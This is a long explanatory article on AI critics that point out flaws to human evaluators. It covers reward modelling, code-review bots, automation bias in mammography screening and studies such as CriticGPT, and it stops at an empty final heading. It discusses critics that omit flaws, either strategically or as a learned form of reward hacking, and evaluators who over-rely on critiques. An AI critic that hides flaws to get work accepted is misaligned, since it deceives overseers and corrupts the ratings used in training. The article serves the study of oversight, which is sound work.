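# AI critics that choose which flaws to show human evaluators

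## What does an AI critic do, and how could its choice of flaws change a verdict?

An AI critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer's flaws. The answer usually comes from another model, the generator, which may be a copy of the critic. A person, the evaluator, reads the comments next to the answer and gives a verdict, such as a rating from 1 to 7 or approval of code for use in a product. Developers build critics because people miss a lot when they judge long or technical work alone. But a critic helps only with the flaws it reports. An omission is a flaw that the critic could have reported but did not, whatever the cause. It can turn a rejection into an acceptance even if every comment is true.

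### How ratings train a model

A rating affects more than one answer, because developers also train models on ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the general procedure. People give feedback on a model's outputs, such as a score or a choice between two outputs. That feedback trains a reward model, which predicts how a person would rate an output that nobody has rated. The generator then produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the generator towards outputs that score well. The reward model saves labour because reinforcement learning needs far more trials than people could rate by hand.

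Part of the appeal of the proposal by Leike and colleagues is that evaluators don't need to be able to do the task themselves. The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge its weak point, which is that training pushes towards a high score, and a high score can fail to reflect quality. They reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed.

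Human ratings can go wrong in a similar way one step earlier. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of finding every bug in a large program or every factual mistake in a long essay, which even a careful reader will struggle to do. If evaluators miss a certain kind of error, the reward model learns to predict ratings that don't reflect it, and the generator isn't rewarded for avoiding it. Consistent misses do more damage than occasional ones. If people catch an error half the time at random, answers containing it still score lower on average, but if they nearly always miss it, training barely penalizes it, and the generator may drift towards answers that look good but contain that kind of error.

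An AI critic is meant to help human evaluators by pointing out flaws, because checking a flaw is much less work than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to criticise short summaries by having them imitate critiques that people had written. One summary in their data placed a story in a medieval kingdom when the setting was actually a video game. An evaluator who is shown a critique with this correction can confirm it in seconds by looking at the text. Evaluators who saw critiques also gave lower ratings, with model-written summaries averaging 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from unaided evaluators.

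### Passing a rating on

Leike and colleagues wanted to extend this to work that no unaided person could judge. In their proposal, recursive reward modelling, people first train a simple agent with ordinary reward modelling. That agent then helps them evaluate a more capable one, which helps them evaluate the next, and so on. For example, a person training a model to write a fantasy novel would not want to read thousands of drafts, so assistant models summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the person rates the novel with that help. People train each assistant in the same way, on a task narrow enough for them to judge.

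Each level relies on feedback from the level below it, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes, and the person does a smaller share of the evaluation at every step. A critic is one such assistant. In the two-step version that Saunders and colleagues describe, the generator is rewarded for answers in which people find no flaws even with the critic's help. This works well if the critic is thorough, but if it never mentions some class of flaw, an answer with that flaw earns the same reward as one without it.

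Leike and colleagues warned of a version of this problem. They said the evaluation must cover every aspect of the task, because the next agent might optimise a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggested using one agent to point out what another agent's evaluation plan had left out, but left open whether errors grow or shrink from level to level. Omitting a flaw could affect later levels because it raises a rating, the rating trains the reward model, the reward model trains the generator, and that generator may help to judge its successor. This is an argument about how the procedure would behave. Saunders and colleagues measured how critiques affected evaluators but did not train a generator on the assisted ratings.

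### Where critics are in use

Outside the laboratory, AI critics are mainly used for code review, in which a developer proposes a change to a codebase (a pull request) and reviewers comment on it before it goes in. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They found that 93% had seen comments from an AI review bot on code they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every internal pull request, and that by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 outside ones a day.

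Developers judge such tools by recall, the share of real flaws that a critique reports, and precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. A critic that reports every possible flaw will catch more real ones but also raise more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues chose to give up some recall for precision because, they reasoned, developers stop using a tool that reports too many false findings. The team can also adjust this balance with instructions that range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible. So a deployed critic may well be designed, sensibly, to leave out some possible flaws.

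*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Meta that ranks its findings by severity and shows only the top few. If it finds nothing worth flagging, and a separate check finds that the code matches what the developer asked for, the developer can vouch for the change and merge it without a colleague reviewing it first. A change can therefore be approved partly because the critic flagged nothing. Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to changes merged this way, though developers reverted them about twice as often as ordinary ones (0.33% against 0.17%).

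In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents should replace mandatory human review for all but high-risk and unusual changes. He concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, whereas a model "may silently produce an approval".

### A program with five flaws

An example with invented numbers shows how omitting a single flaw can change a verdict. Suppose a program has one serious flaw and four minor ones. The evaluator starts from a perfect 7, subtracts 4 points for the serious flaw and half a point for each minor one, and accepts any program rated 5 or higher. Assume for now that the evaluator finds no flaws unaided. The weights are plausible because Saunders and colleagues had evaluators grade flaws as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade about twice as severe as the one before. If a minor flaw lowers the rating by half a point, a critical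 one lowers it by about 4 points. (Their evaluators gave an overall rating and did not subtract points.)

| What the critic reports | What the evaluator reads | Rating | Verdict | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five flaws | All five | 7 − 4 − 2 = 1 | Reject | 5 of 5 |
| The four minor flaws | All four | 7 − 2 = 5 | Accept | 4 of 5 |
| The serious flaw only | That one | 7 − 4 = 3 | Reject | 1 of 5 |
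| All five, serious flaw fifth | The first four | 7 − 2 = 5 | Accept | 5 of 5 |
| All five, serious flaw first | The first four | 7 − 4 − 1.5 = 1.5 | Reject | 5 of 5 |

Precision is 100% in every row because every comment is true. The program fails evaluation with the full critique but passes when one comment is left out. The shorter critique still looks diligent because it makes four separate, true complaints.

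Recall is a poor measure of the damage here because it counts a crash and a clumsy variable name as one flaw each. The critique that leads to the wrong verdict mentions 80% of the flaws, while the one that leads to the right verdict mentions only the serious flaw, which is 20% of them. Weighting the flaws by points is a better measure. The four minor flaws account for 2 of the 6 points that the program deserves to lose, so the misleading critique covers a third of what is wrong with it.

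In the fourth row, the critic omitted nothing but put the serious flaw at the bottom, and the evaluator stopped reading after four comments. Research on human code reviewers makes this plausible. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files shown earlier drew more comments. The number of comments is only a proxy for how well people review, as *Does Order Matter?* (2026) stresses, but the 2022 study also included an experiment that switched the positions of the defective files. Reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding one type of defect when its file came last instead of first, while position made no difference for the other type. The effect may not be the same size for a list of five comments, which is much shorter than a long pull request. Someone or something still has to choose the order. The Meta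 tool sorts by severity, and the study by Saunders and colleagues ordered critiques by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was.

Omitting the serious flaw can change the verdict even if the evaluator sometimes catches it unaided. Suppose they catch it one time in four. The program then gets a 1 a quarter of the time and a 5 otherwise, for an average of 4. A rival program has no serious flaws but seven minor ones, all of which the critic reports, and it gets 3.5. The rival therefore loses, though it would have won 3.5 to 1 if the critic had reported every flaw in both programs. A reward model trained on many such ratings would learn to prefer the program with the serious flaw, and reinforcement learning would push the generator toward writing programs like it.

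### Why a flaw goes unreported

Suppose the critic has commented on the four minor flaws but not the serious one. It may not have detected the serious flaw. For example, a reviewer that receives only the changed lines can miss a fault that depends on code elsewhere in the project. Such blind spots need not be random. Maddila and colleagues sorted 2,000 comments from Meta's existing AI reviewer by topic and compared them with human comments. Security accounted for 2.0% of the AI's comments and 19.1% of the human ones, while best practices accounted for 30.8% and 7.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI because the human sample contained only comments that had led to a code change. Even so, a critic with this profile would tend to report the four minor flaws and miss a security hole without anyone intending it.

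Or the critic may have detected that something was wrong without being able to describe it. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by having the same model predict whether an answer was flawed and write a critique of it. On the summaries, the model's predictions distinguished good answers from bad better than its critiques did. The researchers call the difference the critique–discrimination gap, and describe it as knowledge that models "cannot or do not articulate". Some of that knowledge may be impossible to express in a critique. For example, a model might recognise a summary's writer by their style and predict flaws because that person's summaries tend to have them, without being able to name any flaw in this one.

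The remaining possibility is that the critic could have described the flaw and left it out. This can also be innocent. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit, the chance that it is right times the loss it would prevent, exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Suppose a true finding prevents a loss of 10 units, checking takes 2 and a false alarm does 4 units of harm. The critic should then leave out any flaw it is less than about 43% sure of. If a true finding prevents a loss of 100 units, the threshold drops to about 6%. The rule therefore makes the critic readier to report serious flaws, provided that it recognises them as serious. An omission is strategic, by contrast, when the critic leaves the flaw out to serve an aim of its own, such as getting the answer accepted.

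The remedy depends on why the critic left a flaw out. A critic that misses flaws needs more ability or more context, one that detects flaws but cannot express them needs better training in writing critiques, and one that withholds them needs different incentives. The evaluator cannot tell from the critique which remedy applies, because in every case it contains the same four true comments about the same four minor flaws, and even the wording may be identical.

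False comments are easier to deal with than missing ones, because they make a specific claim about a specific part of the program, which limits the work of checking them. If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, the evaluator can run it on an empty list. Developers do this kind of checking routinely. Among those whom Newman and colleagues asked about AI-generated comments, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Checking does not always settle the matter, and Saunders and colleagues warn that on a task like summarising, a misleading critique of a good answer can be hard to tell from a good critique of a poor one. But to find out whether the critic has left anything out, the evaluator would have to review the whole program, which is the job that the critic was supposed to make easier.

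The same difficulty affects the people who measure critics. They can estimate precision by checking the critic's comments, but to estimate recall they need a list of the real flaws from a source other than the critique. Maddila and colleagues used human reviewers' comments. In one of their tests, Trębacz and colleagues used problems that people had already confirmed, and they acknowledge that such a test set contains only what humans have identified. A critic's measured recall therefore does not fall when it leaves out a flaw that no person has noticed.

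## How far do human evaluators depend on what a critic shows them?

The example of the program with five flaws assumed that an evaluator catches the serious flaw one time in four, with or without a critique. A critique might raise that rate by freeing up time to look for other flaws, or lower it by making the evaluator feel that someone has already looked. If reading four true comments about minor flaws halved the chance of catching the serious one, to one in eight, the program's average rating would rise from 4 to 4.5. The harm from an omission therefore depends partly on how much evaluators still find for themselves when they have a critic's help.

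### Working from the critic's list

The 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues used models that are now old, but the researchers recorded where each criticism came from. Labelers (the paid workers who acted as evaluators) read a summary of one aspect of a long text and wrote as many different criticisms of it as they could. Their instructions were to read only as much of the text as they needed. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by predicted helpfulness, and could click a button to copy a critique into their own answer and edit it there.

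Some of the summaries contained a hard-to-detect flaw that their writers had included deliberately. The writers later checked whether the labelers had found it. Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's list and 27% of the time without it. Labelers who saw the list were still selective about what they accepted. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, and the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with the list.

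Assisted labelers submitted about 50% more criticisms than unaided labelers did. Most of these came from the model's list, and the labelers edited only 15.3% of the ones they took. The number taken from the list roughly equalled the unaided total, so assisted labelers wrote about half as many criticisms themselves as unaided labelers did. This doesn't prove that they searched less, because someone who spots a flaw and then sees it on the list will naturally click the button instead of typing. They also spent at least as long on the task. Relying on the list is good if the critic is honestly trying to help, but it would give a selective critic a lot of influence over which flaws evaluators report.

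The 45% figure averages over all the flaws, so it doesn't show how often labelers found the ones missing from the list. As an invented example, suppose the list contained the intended flaw for half of the misleading summaries. Labelers might have found 63% of the listed flaws and 27% of the unlisted ones, the same rate as without help. Or they might have found 75% of the listed flaws and only 15% of the unlisted ones. Both combinations average 45%, but in the second case the critic has made people much worse at finding whatever it left out. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to split the results by whether the aid pointed to the flaw, as has been done in breast cancer screening.

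### Cancers that the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection software analyses mammograms (breast X-rays) and marks areas that might contain cancer. A film reader, such as a radiologist or a trained radiographer, then decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. The software also marks a lot of healthy tissue.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 film readers 60 cases, 30 of which had cancer. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Of the 30 cancer cases, the software had marked 10 correctly, marked 11 only in the wrong places, and left 9 unmarked. The readers did so badly that the researchers recruited 19 others to judge the same films without the software, to find out whether the cases were simply hard.

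| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The difficulty of the cases was only part of the explanation. On cancers the software hadn't marked, readers using it made the correct decision less than half as often as readers without it. Six senior readers then reviewed the cancers, and the researchers identified six that were probably invisible on the films. With those six removed, 33% of decisions on unmarked cancers were correct with the software and 54% without it.

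The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they only thought of the second group after seeing the results of the first. In the table, readers with the software called back fewer patients of every kind, including those whose cancers it had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to call patients back in general. With the invisible cancers removed, the gap between the groups was 9 percentage points for correctly marked cancers (not statistically significant), 12 for wrongly marked ones and 21 for unmarked ones. If the 9 points reflect a difference between the groups of readers, the absence of marks accounts for roughly 12 of the 21 points for unmarked cancers. This is a crude adjustment, since the three sets of cancers also differed in difficulty.

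An unmarked film is like a code change on which a review bot makes no comment, while a film marked only in the wrong places is more like the critique that lists the four minor flaws. The gap was smaller for wrongly marked films, so a partial list may mislead people less than no comment at all.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the effect. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and been reassured by the absence of a mark. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) gives some support to the second explanation. In one experiment it reports, people more often mistook a cancer for a benign lump when the software had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory found this in only some of its experiments.

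The 20 readers had reason to trust an unmarked film. They had used the same software in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers, and nobody told them that the new set contained nine. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five said its marks had been more useful this time.

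The earlier trial provides a check that doesn't depend on comparing different people, because each of its 50 readers judged the same 180 cases with and without the software. The original analysis found no significant average effect. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data by the difficulty of the cancer and the ability of the reader. For the 44 weaker readers, the software raised the chance of catching one of the 45 easier cancers, most of which it had marked, by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it lowered the chance of catching one of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about two more missed cancers per reader.

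The estimate of that loss comes from only six readers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The analysis was also exploratory, and the researchers chose its dividing lines after fitting their model to the data. People selected for high unaided scores will tend to do a little worse the next time by chance alone, although Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this had much influence. If the result is real, an average over all evaluators would hide the loss. The result would also weaken the case for relying on expert evaluators to catch a critic's omissions, because the experts lost the most on the cases where their own judgement mattered.

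### Searching before seeing the marks

Laboratory experiments allow more control, but they use untrained people. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reviews earlier experiments in which volunteers searched mammograms for rare cancers. Correct computer marks helped them, but they missed many more cancers when the mark was absent or in the wrong place. Kunar then tested whether the timing of the marks matters. Volunteers who had to search the image before the marks appeared missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks were there from the start, with no more false alarms. In another experiment, volunteers could choose whether to see the marks and asked for them on only 34% of trials.

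According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009), US rules require radiologists to interpret the images before they see the software's marks, and forbid them to disregard a finding because the software didn't mark it. But an instruction may not be enough. The readers in the 2004 study also had instructions to look at the films normally before looking at the software's output. And Kunar cites eye-tracking research in which people who expected to see marks afterwards looked at less of the image the first time.

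An evaluator working with an AI critic could similarly write down their own findings before seeing the critique. This would take some of the time the critic is supposed to save, and it would help only with flaws the evaluator can find without help.

It's hard to say how large the effect would be for AI critiques. Marks on an image attract the eye, and *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) suggests that this may make over-reliance worse. A written critique attracts the eye less, but it gives reasons, and a page of sensible comments may look more like a complete review than a red box does. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In one experiment that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time and 30% of targets that appeared 1% of the time. Flaws in AI-written work are often much more common than cancers in screening, so evaluators may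 keep searching for longer.

AI critics could also be worse than the screening software, because a critic that omits flaws strategically could choose the ones the evaluator is least likely to find alone. The software had no aim of its own and missed whatever its algorithm was bad at detecting.

### Deferring to the model

The film readers could find many cancers without help, but an evaluator of a capable AI system may be unable to judge its answer at all, and may then be tempted to accept whatever it says. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how people behave in this position, beginning with a reanalysis of an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people could get useful help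 from a model while catching its mistakes.

On the factual questions in that experiment, however, longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy. People who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations, which may explain part of the correlation. A second set of questions, about long stories that participants didn't have time to read, showed no such pattern, as one would expect if the strategy depends on already knowing some answers.

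A person who answers the questions they know and copies a model on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work, without assessing the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 70%. The model gets 75% of the questions right, whether or not the person knows the answer. By copying the model instead of guessing, the person scores 85% (40% plus three-quarters of the remaining 60%). But once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, the person adds nothing. An evaluator who relies on a critic in this way would notice an omitted flaw only if they already knew about it.

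To make this strategy less useful, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people can't answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language). In their preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. The model's direct answer was right for three of each person's four questions. People who only talked to the model finished with 69% accuracy, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its direct answer. Others first read arguments from the model for both options and scored 73%, which was not a significant improvement overall.

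In the extended version of the study, also titled *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), only 72 of the 192 participants (38%) answered correctly when the model's direct answer was wrong. Guessing would have given about half. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer, so participants only had to agree with it. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read arguments for both options did better on the questions the model got wrong.

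The main experiment was closer to a serious review. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants gave their initial probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was again 75%. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

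Participants who had the list finished with 73% accuracy and those without it with 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither group did better than they would have by accepting every answer from the model. On average, doing research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right.

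Participants' explanations show how this happened. One who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "There [was] no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Others described going through the suggested questions one by one and finding that everything agreed with the model. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to assess the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Every list contained at least one question likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but on average only 39% of the questions were likely to do so, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had labelled high priority.

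GPT-4 was bad at choosing what to check here, though it had no apparent aim of misleading anyone. People who followed its choices could do 20 minutes of honest research without finding the error. A critic's list of flaws could direct evaluators' attention in the same way. The comparison is loose, because these participants were judging a model's answer to a question outside their expertise, and the model was arguing for the answer instead of criticising it. The models also date from 2023. Recchia and colleagues say the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better methods of oversight.

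### One critique and four ratings

A small study of scientific peer review comes closer to the situation of an evaluator with an AI critic. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique, without a rating, of a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected. Four researchers rated the paper after reading the critique. They could also open the paper, but two of them never did. Their ratings out of 10 were 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's original reviewers, working from the paper, had given 3, 6, 6 and 8.

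Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the ratings near the borderline. But with one paper, four raters and no comparison group, the narrower spread could also be due to chance or to differences between the people. The critique also didn't fully determine the verdict, since ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 based on the same critique. The people and the model evidently weighed the same strengths and weaknesses differently, so an evaluator's own standards still matter even when a critic chooses what they read.

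None of these experiments with language models varied which true flaws people saw. Saunders and colleagues compared giving people a list with giving them none, and Wang and colleagues gave everyone the same critique. The laboratory work on mammograms comes closest, because the experimenters controlled which cancers were marked, but each image contained at most one cancer and the volunteers had no training.

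A direct test would use answers whose flaws the researchers know, including one serious flaw in each. The researchers would randomly assign each evaluator to see no critique, a full critique, or the same critique without the comment on the serious flaw. The difference in verdicts between the full and shortened critiques would measure how much the omission matters. Comparing the shortened critique with no critique would show whether the remaining comments make evaluators more or less likely to find the serious flaw themselves. The researchers should also vary how hard the omitted flaw is to find, because results for flaws that evaluators often catch unaided would be weak evidence about a critic that hides flaws they usually miss.

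## Can training alone teach a critic to leave flaws out?

A critic can learn to leave flaws out without having any aim of its own. Developers can train critics, like generators, on people's ratings. A comment then raises the critic's score if the rater recognises it as important, and lowers the score if the rater thinks the comment is wrong or petty. The score doesn't drop when the critic leaves out a flaw that the rater never learns of.

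Suppose, with invented numbers, that a comment gains 1 point when the rater accepts it and loses 1 point when the rater rejects it. The program under review crashes on an empty list. Raters can confirm this in seconds, so they accept a comment about it 90% of the time. The program also has a timing bug that appears only under heavy load, and raters accept a comment about this bug 30% of the time. On average, the comment about the crash earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points and the comment about the timing bug earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Training would tend to remove the comment about the timing bug, however sure the critic is that the bug exists. The rule that Trębacz and colleagues proposed for deployed reviewers also drops some comments, but it depends on how likely a comment is to be correct, while this reward depends on how likely it is to convince the rater.

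If critiques score higher without a comment that evaluators find unconvincing, training makes the critic more likely to leave that comment out, even when the flaw it describes is real. This would be a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. The critic can learn to do this without having to represent the flaw as something to hide, so it is different from withholding the flaw on purpose.

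### Training on contractors' ratings

The best-documented case is CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained it to criticise code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Its critiques quote passages from the code and comment on each.

The researchers saw that contractors might struggle to notice important problems that a critique had missed. They therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The researchers let the contractors test bugs on an existing critic and told them to use bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

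The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problems, and whether it contained petty or made-up complaints. Finally, the contractor rated each critique's overall quality, following instructions that favoured accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques. The reward model learned to predict only this overall rating, so a critic could compensate for an omission by being brief and avoiding false alarms.

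The critic trained with reinforcement learning against this reward model missed fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did when prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching its performance by scale alone would have taken about 30 times as much pre-training compute. Contractors reviewing the code themselves caught far fewer planted bugs than either model, though they spent a median of 50 minutes on each review.

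The results were less clear on bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally and a contractor had caught. The critic trained by reinforcement learning alone could be less comprehensive on these bugs than prompted ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues think this was partly because the critic had become more conservative, with much higher precision but lower recall, and partly because it had received less training compute. CriticGPT had both higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so the study doesn't show that training on ratings lowers recall in general.

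A more specific finding fits the reward-hacking account better. Compared with ChatGPT, the trained critic did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues write that "it learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the planted bugs. The critic may have lost some ability to detect those errors or stopped reporting them. Making it write more comments and choosing among the results produced more comprehensive critiques of natural bugs, which suggests that it could still write at least some of the missing comments.

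Contractors didn't fully make up for the omissions. In another part of the study, they wrote reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often. The resulting reviews were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer made-up bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques, but weren't more comprehensive. One would expect this if checking comments is easier than finding omissions.

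### Choosing how many flaws to show

Training isn't the only thing that determines what CriticGPT reports. The standard version also uses a search that generates several critiques and selects one. The search forces the model to quote a passage and comment on it, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another quotation from each. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the search selects the one with the highest value of

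reward score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1, their totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search selects the shorter critique. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it selects the longer one. The choice changes at 0.2, where the totals are equal. If only the longer critique mentions the program's one serious flaw, the modifier determines whether the evaluator reads about it.

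The modifier adds the same amount for a comment about a security hole as for one about a variable name. The reward score can be higher for the security hole, but only to the extent that raters recognised such comments as important. No setting can add a flaw that none of the 28 candidates mentions. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five highlighted passages, and used the one that averaged four unless they said otherwise.

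They also say they don't know which balance would best help people rate a model's outputs during training. Finding out would require collecting ratings and training a model separately at each setting, which they considered too expensive. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the balance should depend on the use. A critic that checks code during a generator's training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is oversensitive, whereas precision matters more for one that comments on developers' work. This seems sensible, but it doesn't settle how to set a critic whose comments go to people producing ratings for training, as in McAleese and colleagues' plan. Too many false alarms could mislead those people, and too few comments could repeatedly leave the same flaws unpenalized.

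Newer models also struggle to balance precision and recall. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared 12 combinations of models and code-review systems against 1,505 reference comments. The combinations with the highest recall, 23–29%, had a precision of only 7–8%. The paper's own system had higher precision, 25–38%, but lower recall, 12–20%.

McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the ratings could make the trained model worse. For example, contractors who all start from the same critic's output may overlook the same bugs.

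Higher average recall doesn't rule out that a critic has learned to leave some flaws out. *VeriPhy* (2026) describes a critic for world models (AI systems that simulate physical scenes) that uses written lessons drawn from earlier examples. With the lessons, it found 375 of 502 known flaws, up from 340. It found 62 flaws it had missed before, but missed 27 it had found before. The lessons changed the critic's instructions and not its weights, so this isn't a case of reward hacking, but it shows that a critic can find more flaws overall and still start missing some it used to find.

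### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models are a cleaner test of how a reward affects a critique. Such a model writes out its reasons before it chooses the better of two responses. Developers usually reward it when its choice matches a person's, so the reasons affect the reward only if they change the choice.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the person's reasons these models recover. They used GPT-5 to split people's written explanations into separate points, and kept the examples with three to seven points. Each tested model listed its five main reasons, and another model matched them to the human points. Each reason could match at most one point, so one vague complaint couldn't earn credit for several. A model's rationale consistency is the share of human points it recovers, a kind of recall.

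One of their examples asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, telling people to play in advance to relieve stress. People preferred response B because response A left out the game's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit. They also noted that B didn't mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, but o3 identified three of these four points and o3-mini identified none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and clear labels, and criticised A for not mentioning the character count, without checking how long A's advertisements were.

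Across the whole test, o3-mini chose the preferred response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models recovered only around 40% of the human points.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained models in two ways that differed only in the reward. One rewarded only the correct choice. The other multiplied that reward by a score for matching the human reasons, which was higher when the matching reasons came early in the list.

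| Measure | Before training | Reward for the choice only | Reward for the choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points recovered, mixed tasks | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Human points recovered, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

During training, the two kinds of model earned nearly the same reward for their choices. The model trained on choices alone had stopped doing some of the checking, apparently because cues that took less work led to the right choice about as often. Mentioning flaws in the response it preferred, such as the missing message in B, would also have done little to raise its reward.

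The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term other researchers use for a model that hides its aims to pass training. Here it means only that the model gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and nothing in the experiment suggests a hidden aim. Some of the unmatched reasons may also have been valid points that people didn't write down. But that can't easily explain why the two rewards had such different effects, since both were judged against the same human points.

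The reasons also mattered when Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a generator with each reward model. The generator trained with the better-reasoning one scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62% for the other. Its advantage on a set of hard prompts was about 2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that creative-writing prompts contain requirements, such as word limits, that a superficial reward model doesn't check.

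Part of the problem is that a model choosing between two responses can often be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely reached correct answers in mathematics through invalid reasoning, but when comparing two responses they often chose correctly and gave a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these critiques made false claims, while others made accurate but petty ones and missed the main flaw.

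Newer critics with better tools may do less of this. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models that could run the code reviewed 90 patches (proposed code changes), 55 of which were wrong despite passing the usual tests. When the models rejected a wrong patch, most of their reviews named the defect that a stricter test had exposed. Approving wrong patches was the larger problem. Opus 5.5, the most accurate of the three, accepted 67% of them at low effort and 45% at high effort.

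This supports the view that some omissions happen because the critic didn't look hard enough, rather than because it withheld what it found. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether training contributed to this. They also found that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so the reviewers may deserve a better score.

### Rewarding critics for more than the verdict

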